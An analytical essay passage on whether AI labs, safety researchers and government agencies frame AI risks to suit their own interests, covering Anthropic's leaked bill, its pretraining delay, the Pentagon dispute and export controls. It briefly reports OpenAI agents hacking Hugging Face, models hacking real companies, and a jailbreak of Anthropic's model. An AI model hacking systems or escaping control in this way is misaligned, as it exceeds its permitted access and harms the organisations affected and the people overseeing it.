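The plaintiffs' theory makes economic sense. AI companies spend heavily on research to keep customers from leaving, and if they all cut back, they save money without losing customers. Acting in public doesn't rule out collusion, since competitors can signal their intentions openly. Even the outside evaluators could serve a cartel, which needs some way to catch members who cheat.

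Unlike a cartel, which would keep the savings, a company worried about safety would spend them on safety, but the companies haven't published the accounts needed to check. For now the lawsuit is an allegation and is weak evidence of motive. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to make such discussions legal. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption, so neither he nor OpenAI can easily use the lawsuit as an excuse for not doing it.

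### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is unusually good evidence because the company didn't write it for the public. Critics thought it showed a gap between Anthropic's public and private positions.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. AI companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as payment didn't depend on the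 result.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes these objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.
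- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but the draft didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- The draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as the FRONTIER Act would. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

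Hashim concludes that business interests won. But he admits that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on companies' security and on handling models that escape or automate AI research.

Anthropic's explanation of its draft bill changed over time. A spokesperson first said the draft represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Days later Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, called the text a translation of the framework for a few congressional offices, in an answer quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino defended a demanding court test as protection against abuse of the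 power to halt a model, noted that the damage thresholds came from California law, and promised to narrow the override of state laws. In December, Amodei said he had never read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

By then he had published principles for a federal law that were much closer to what the critics wanted:

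| Subject | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with the government and certify themselves | Work for the government or hold a license from it |
| Blocking a model | A court decides, and only for imminent risks | The government can block releases and internal training through a defined process |
| State laws | Federal law overrides several of them | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can usually go further |

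The draft is the clearest case in which Anthropic favored the safeguard that suited it. The draft accepted outside evaluation, which Anthropic already had, but made it hard for anyone to act on the results. This matches Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. A sincere company might still have written the draft. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't also limit regulation, so Anthropic may have been offering a compromise. Anthropic also had reason to fear arbitrary treatment by the government after its dispute with Hegseth over military uses of its models, although wanting protection from the government is an organizational interest too. Principles in an essay commit a company to less than legislative text does, so the next draft that Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence of what it wants.

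### The six-week delay

In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable toward safety-related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

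Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more: if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

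Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimating that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used a model by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, so this is not independent confirmation. Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and Anthropic's own measures fall far short of that.

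The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures the delay's effect on safety and leaves out its cost to Anthropic. The next model could reach customers six weeks late even if much more advanced AI arrives almost on time. But the company can reduce the loss by using the idle computing power for other research or for serving customers. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons in one morning, and investors may have liked the prospect of regulation or the company's reputation for caution. Still, the rise gives no sign that they expected a large loss.

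A company acting from commercial interest would be expected to choose a delay that is visible, short and easy to reverse. One acting from sincere concern would be expected to delay longer, unless it thought that falling behind would put less careful developers in charge. A six-week delay is compatible with both motives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said of earlier slowdowns at Anthropic that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could check whether Anthropic followed a rule it had set in advance, but they can't tell whether it would have been ready to start training in November anyway.

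Moving 100 specialists is more convincing, since they could have been improving products. Amodei simultaneously announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. That is also more convincing, because holding back a model that is ready to sell gives up revenue immediately, which a company wouldn't do under the sales-pitch account. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the pause lasts and whether OpenAI or Google sells a comparable model in the meantime.

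## How a safety team's place in a company affects its view of risk

A safety team has interests that differ from the company's. Like any department, it wants more people, and Anthropic's safety teams gained them when the company moved more than 100 technical employees toward safety-related work. A safety team also needs computing power for experiments and early access to new models, which outsiders usually can't study before release. It needs executives to listen to it, and its members want to keep their jobs.

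A team with these interests would be expected to stress dangers that technical work inside a leading company can reduce, such as a model that pursues the wrong goals or helps someone build a weapon. It would say less about racing and the concentration of power, which better training methods can't fix. It would welcome a slowdown in which safety research continues, because that frees computing power for its experiments. It would dislike a ban on building advanced models, and dislike even more the idea that its members ought to quit. The prediction fails if safety staff call for their own company to stop alone, or say that their research isn't worth doing.

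A safety team has conflicting interests in how much danger it reports. A team that found nothing to worry about would struggle to defend its budget, but so would one that called the problem hopeless. High pay, shares that vest over time and the wish to keep executives' trust all favor reassurance. Colleagues and career incentives can favor alarm, since a researcher can build a reputation by catching a model misbehaving, and many organizations that fund or hire safety researchers prefer people who are already worried. The theory therefore can't predict whether a team will be too alarmed or too calm, and its prediction about remedies is easier to test.

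### Three statements from Anthropic staff

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were racing because they believed no rival would be as careful.

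Coxon had little to gain financially. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticizing. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he hadn't been there long. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that competition would make it cut corners later. He worked on pretraining, so his resignation shows little about how safety teams think.

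Two people who did lead safety teams then publicly backed Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, who replied to Coxon that he put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about the much more capable systems that might result once AI helps to build its own successors.

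Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue building AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise win. He wrote that researchers can "nudge" AIs toward better behavior but can't reliably align them. Insofar as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He said he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

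An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the "unprecedented risks" of AI. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. It also said it wanted a lawful way for the whole industry to pace the release of powerful models.

Parts of these statements fit the prediction. Hubinger saw little risk in the models that Anthropic sells today and a great deal in models that nobody has built. Marks described a danger that his own research might reduce. But he also cited current models that had hacked into real companies, which was less convenient for his employer. Both men admitted that their field had not solved its central problem. That admission reveals little about their motives, because a critic could call it a request for a bigger budget and a defender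 could call it an embarrassing confession.

The timing is more informative. When they spoke out in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as mid-October, so employees with shares had reason to avoid frightening investors. Critics who think alarm raises the company's value have yet to show that it does.

It is also unclear how many colleagues share these views. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies agrees with him, though perhaps not a majority. Lambert also thinks many of these employees, especially at Anthropic, are "out of touch" in ways that affect their forecasts.

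### What safety staff ask for

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't call for a slowdown yet. One would expect a safety team to favor this kind of remedy, but Anthropic's chief executive also signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so support for it doesn't distinguish safety staff from management.

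Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the statement's references to developing "security measures" and strengthening oversight suggest that familiar methods could control a superintelligence. Soares thinks these methods would be useless against AI that rapidly improves itself. Mowshowitz, who quotes him at length in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), agrees that the wording is soft but thinks fewer people would have signed a stronger statement.

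Some safety staff went further in their comments on the statement. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A ban could end much of the work that OpenAI pays him to do, so his comment counts against the prediction. But he was asking for international action, not for OpenAI to stop alone.

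Bagiński and Buteau argue in *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many worried people inside AI companies would prefer a ban to the current race and should say so. If that is right, these researchers understate their views in public, which is a sign of deliberate messaging.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that an employee who kept criticizing the industry on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and that senior managers might start to see safety researchers as troublemakers. The researcher expected to do more good by influencing those managers than by speaking publicly, and advised listeners to assume that nobody representing a large company is fully speaking their mind.

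This is a reasonable bargain if the influence is real. But a safety team that wants influence can end up describing risks more mildly in public, even when everyone on the team is sincere. A critic in the same discussion objected that companies use alignment research to justify continuing, so researchers who keep quiet help make the race look acceptable. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* takes a similar view, and its discussion includes a call for everyone in AI safety to stop condoning work at these companies. The DeepMind researcher doubted that a mass resignation would achieve much, because a company could present ordinary product work, such as training a model not to flatter its users, as alignment research.

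### Before and after leaving OpenAI

If a job at an AI company makes people less worried, or makes them hide their worry, they should sound more alarmed after they leave. The best-known departures only partly fit this prediction. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned the same month amid disputes over how much priority to give safety (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). But when OpenAI put the two men in charge of research on controlling superintelligence in 2023, its announcement already mentioned human extinction as a possible outcome.

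Leike therefore recognized and said that AI might be dangerous before he left OpenAI. Afterward, he added criticism of the company's priorities. Similarly, in July, while still at Anthropic, Coxon signed a statement about AI progress outrunning human control, and in September he accused the company of "gambling with our lives." Leaving changed whom both men blamed more than it changed their view of the dangers.

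Leike's complaint is also what one would expect from a manager whose team had lost a contest for resources. By July 2026 he was working at Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as the safer company. His criticism therefore matched his interests, though that doesn't make it false. Coxon's criticism is easier to trust because he criticized both companies and gave up shares to do it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that they had signed. Silence from employees who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied. Fear can also keep people quiet without a contract. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even at a time when they didn't much care whether they stayed.

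Anthropic had largely escaped such public criticism before Coxon, though Mrinank Sharma had resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril." Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Landymore notes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that he had worked on defenses against bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

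### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company can take risks that almost none of its staff would choose, because damage beyond bankruptcy costs the company nothing more. If releasing a model now has a 1 percent chance of ending the world and waiting has a 5 percent chance of bankrupting the company, a company that follows only its financial interest will release the model, other things being equal.

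The employees would presumably rather wait, but the essay describes several ways in which the company might release the model anyway:

- Hiring. The company can recruit people who think the risk is small, or who are unlikely to object.
- Replacement. An employee who refuses to help loses a job and causes only a short delay. If everyone refused, the company would have to stop, but nobody gains much by refusing alone.
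- Isolation. The company can keep a team that understands the danger but starve it of money or keep it away from other staff until its members leave.

Nobody has to plan any of this, since companies that happen to hire and promote in these ways may grow faster than the others. The essay presents its list as proof that this can happen and doesn't claim that these are the main forces in real companies.

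Growth makes the effect stronger. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 400 would delay a risky release. Half of those 400 quit, and the company then grows to 2,000 by hiring 1,200 people, one in five of whom would delay it. The company now employs 440 cautious people, more than before, but their share has fallen from 40 percent to 22 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay said that the company had roughly doubled every year and that its culture had inevitably splintered.

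The same employee agreed that selective hiring was "very real", because many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, but disagreed that the company deliberately drives such people out. Most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy, and the employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs. Most of the rest see their work as just a job and don't have strong views about where the technology is heading. Another commenter replied that this kind of filtering works by making people feel sidelined. The distinction matters less to an outsider, since the company loses cautious people either way.

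If some of the people who leave OpenAI go to Anthropic, as Leike did, OpenAI becomes less cautious and Anthropic becomes more so. The first day's signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* fit this pattern. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. The count is weak evidence of what the other employees thought, since many may not have heard of the statement yet. Almost a quarter of those who had signed withheld their names, even though their employers mostly supported the statement or had senior staff among the signatories.

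Marks's claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" is a problem for the argument, because senior staff should be the least worried if companies promoted people for being relaxed about the danger. But worried people may also persuade themselves to go ahead. One commenter on the essay pointed out that employees often want their company to survive because they expect it to use its power better than whoever would replace it. This can't be true of every company, though it may be true of one. Coxon said that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helps people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

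The essay's author and a commenter also recognized that the argument is hard to disprove. If a study found no bias in a company's hiring policy, a critic could always blame something subtler, such as interviewers' sense of who fits the culture. A fair test would specify the mechanism in advance. For example, if departures make a company less cautious, employees who signed the July statement should leave OpenAI faster than similar colleagues who didn't.

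### What safety leaders would spend more on

A survey from February 2026 suggests that people who work on AI safety don't want more money for technical research, which they should want if they simply favored their own field. The respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction and similar risks, and 59 of them let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent.

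Respondents could name up to three fields that most deserved significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15 percent. On a separate question, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents on average leaned slightly toward spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, but those who expected advanced AI soonest leaned toward spending more.

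The respondents gave low priority to the kind of research that company safety teams do, which is evidence against a simple self-interest explanation. In memos written for the meeting, attendees also broadly agreed that the field lacks skilled people more than money, which people hoping to raise funds would be unlikely to say. But the survey asked about additional resources, so a respondent could consider technical research the most important work and still give it low priority, believing that companies already fund enough of it.

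The choice of attendees limits what can be concluded from the poll. One critic complained that the organizers chose people partly for their agreement with a particular circle, recommended memos by some of its central figures, and then polled the attendees. The critic guessed that this circle accounts for about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and extinction. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos got the most attention.

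The published results also don't separate company employees from people who run policy groups or advise governments. A call for more policy work serves a policy group's interests as much as a call for more technical research would serve a safety team's.

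## Whether government agencies see the AI risks that fit their mission

The second test, whether views change when position changes, works better for government agencies than for individual researchers. A researcher who changes employers also learns new things at the new one, but a minister can change an agency's name and mission overnight while its staff and the models they study stay the same.

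Elected leaders can produce the same pattern as agency interest. If a president dislikes regulation and every agency then stops mentioning bias, the agencies may be following orders. Two comparisons help separate these explanations. If one agency changes which dangers it emphasizes under new leaders, the leaders are the more likely cause. If agencies under the same leaders emphasize different dangers, the differences more likely come from their missions.

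### Two safety institutes with new names

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and promised at the launch to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The table compares the original remit, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), with the announcement of the new name, in its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and with the examples of current research on the institute's website.

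| Risk | 2023 remit | February 2025 announcement | Current examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Emphasized | Cyberattacks |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Only cybercrime in general | Added, with a new criminal misuse team | Not listed |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Not listed |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
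| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned | Included, under three headings |

Ministers denied that much had changed. Kyle told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The 2023 remit contradicts this, since it included testing for biased output and systemic discrimination, but Kyle may have been right about the staff's actual work.

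Kyle (2025) gave a parliamentary committee two reasons for the change. Over 18 months, models had become clearly better at tasks that matter to national security, and the public expected such an institute to deal with security. Other programs in the same department would handle bias. Kyle also warned in the letter that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained a concern after the change even though the announcement had not mentioned it.

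Some experts feared that the government was making a larger shift, from safety to national security, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, took the AI Security Institute's partnership with Ministry of Defence scientists as a sign that the government wanted to use advanced AI for defense. The AI Security Institute's current research examples suggest that the critics were right about bias but too pessimistic about the larger shift.

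The American institute changed more. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce presented the institute's strategy as part of President Biden's approach to AI safety and planned a global network of similar institutes. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also lists hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and assigns CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The statement doesn't mention discrimination or loss of control.

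Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a milder view, describing the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). That is a fair description of the testing for weapons and cyberattacks. But in 2025, the requirement that risks be "demonstrable" excluded dangers that nobody had yet seen outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, which demonstrated at least a small loss of control. If CAISI still leaves this risk out, the requirement was not the real reason for excluding it.

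Of the three possible causes of these changes, the host department is the easiest to rule out, because neither institute changed departments. The British institute stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. New evidence could justify more work on weapons and cyberattacks, but not less on bias, because neither government offered any evidence that bias had become less of a problem.

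Elected leadership best fits the changes at the American and British institutes, which both came within eight months of a new government taking office. The American change matched Trump's hostility to regulation, and Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language resembled the new American administration's. However, British leaders changed their institute's name and partners more than its research, so a new government doesn't always bring a new threat model.

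The original British remit already reflected organizational interest. The 2023 paper argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. This is true, and it also gave the new institute a job that no university or company could take from it. Since before its name change, the institute has also depended on companies to let it test models before release, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. On the day Kyle announced the new name, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services, which made the government a prospective customer of a company whose models it tests.

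### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Agencies seldom publish their reasons for judging something dangerous. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had to do so after Anthropic sued. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out, or declare its product essential to national security and compel it to supply the military.

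Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation about an hour later and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

The two sides described different dangers:

- The Pentagon's case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that the military would have to rely on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. He also cited Anthropic's demand for limits beyond those in law and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
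- Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. The company also said that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. Its limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

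According to the order, Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract. He had spent three months failing to get the supplier's agreement, so he was badly placed to judge how dangerous the supplier was. The order also describes an email he sent Amodei on March 4, two days after the date on his memo, with a new draft of the contract and the comment "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that the memo was at least partly deliberate messaging.

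The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law, but on September 25 a second court, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

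The appeals court decided that the Pentagon was entitled to fear sabotage, which is a weaker finding than that sabotage was likely. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). Because the judges deferred to the military, their decisions add little evidence about whether its threat assessment was right.

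Armed services have long valued autonomy, and a supplier's veto over two kinds of operation threatens it. That explains why Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power", but not the timing of his complaint. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits under Biden and through most of Trump's first year back in office. It had also given Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The model was no less trustworthy by the time of the complaint, but Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that all AI contracts allow any lawful use, and Anthropic had argued about it in public.

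Other agencies' responses show how much the president's order mattered. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the housing finance regulator restricted or stopped their use of Claude, though none of them had a military operation to protect. One State Department message gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president. The fact that a dozen agencies dropped Claude therefore does not show that each had found a danger.

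The dispute also suggests that Anthropic's refusal was not just marketing. The company knew of Hegseth's threat when it refused, and later estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Some customers may admire Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, but few companies would risk that much revenue to improve their image.

### Whether military use has loosened the meaning of "safety"

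Ten months before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made a broader charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accused AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while lowering its standards.

Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and helped to found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that a nuclear plant should expose people to no more risk than ordinary life does, or about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for a risk at least a thousand times lower. Engineers estimated the risks, but Starr thought a democratic society had to decide which to accept. He believed that autocracies and military organizations gave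 too little weight to harm to individuals.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that nobody has set such a limit for AI. Without one, the people who build AI decide what is safe enough, and they cite a race with China and speculative extinction risks as reasons to adopt it quickly. Terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" (a documented engineering argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) make a model sound as thoroughly checked as a reactor. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this makes the military less secure, because adversaries can exploit the flaws of systems that would have failed the older tests.

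Defenders of rapid adoption reply that waiting has risks too. An army that demands the level of proof expected of a nuclear reactor may face an enemy that didn't wait, and soldiers may die because they lack a tool that works most of the time. In his January memo, Hegseth expressed this view as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product (Thayer, 2026, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Thayer's point is sound, but it supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude and would no longer depend on one provider.

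Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system only has to make fewer mistakes than a person. If soldiers misidentify three targets in 1,000 and an AI system misidentifies one, the system is safer on average. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this comparison because AI makes mistakes that are hard to predict and unlike human ones. If 500 drones run the same model, an enemy who discovers what confuses one can confuse them all, whereas 500 soldiers make different mistakes. The case for using AI in defense is therefore strongest for tasks where a person checks each result, and weakest for the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

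The charge that the meaning of safety has loosened seems right to me, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it harder to say who is responsible. Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about extinction, made the traditional engineer's argument that its product wasn't reliable enough for the job, and the Pentagon treated that refusal as the threat. Government officials have also changed the vocabulary, using "alignment" in a sense that AI researchers don't. Lutnick said in June that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure one of its models' "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

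### The export-control directive of June 12

Lutnick was explaining the end of the year's second confrontation. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It complied by disabling both models for every customer.

The government said it feared espionage. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing a letter obtained by Reuters, reports that Lutnick worried that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details. The company believed the real cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. As far as it knew, this one involved only asking Fable to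 read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling a product for this reason would halt new releases across the industry.

Each account suited the party giving it, but Anthropic had some outside support. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) also cites media reports that researchers at Amazon had found the problem and taken it to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells rival models, so it could have benefited from either helping or hurting Anthropic.

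The Commerce Department's powers shaped its remedy. A jailbreak is a defect in a product, and an American criminal can use it as easily as a Russian spy can. But the department's main power here was over exports, so it restricted foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends private letters of this kind to companies that sell chips to particular customers, but that an order covering every foreigner in the world is unprecedented. It adds that the department may have had no other tool because there were no broader safety rules.

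Agency interest doesn't explain the timing, because the same department had the same powers in May 2025, when it announced that it would scrap Biden's export rule for AI because it would have "stifled American innovation". Models had since become far better at finding software flaws, which is a reasonable ground for changing policy. Some observers instead suspected continuing hostility toward Anthropic, and Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by posting that every day showed why the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. However, according to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation.

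Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the department soon let some trusted partners use the models. The department withdrew all the restrictions on June 30 without having published its evidence of the danger or explained what had removed it. Anthropic had accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The June order gave the company a new reason to want court involvement, which its leaked draft bill later required.

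### Different agencies, different dangers

In the first half of 2026, parts of one administration looked at Anthropic's models and saw different things. The Pentagon saw an unreliable supplier and the Commerce Department saw a prize for foreign spies. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in the spring, as did NASA. All of them answered to the same president, so this variety is the best evidence in these cases that an agency's mission matters. Regulators elsewhere add to it:

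| Body | Its main power | Danger it has stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Choosing and excluding suppliers | A supplier that limits or sabotages military use |
| US Commerce Department | Licensing exports | Foreign military intelligence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing, with no power to block a model | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing the EU's AI Act | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
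| US Federal Trade Commission | Investigating unfair business practices and mergers | Chatbots that harm children, and big technology companies' stakes in AI developers |

The EU AI Office's list comes from the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose AI. The list includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

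The Federal Trade Commission is the most useful case for separating the influence of mission from that of politics. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, its staff reported on the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. That September, under Trump, it opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children. The new leaders chose a different subject, but both fell within the agency's usual work on competition and consumer protection. Leaders seem to choose among the risks that an agency's legal powers allow it to address.

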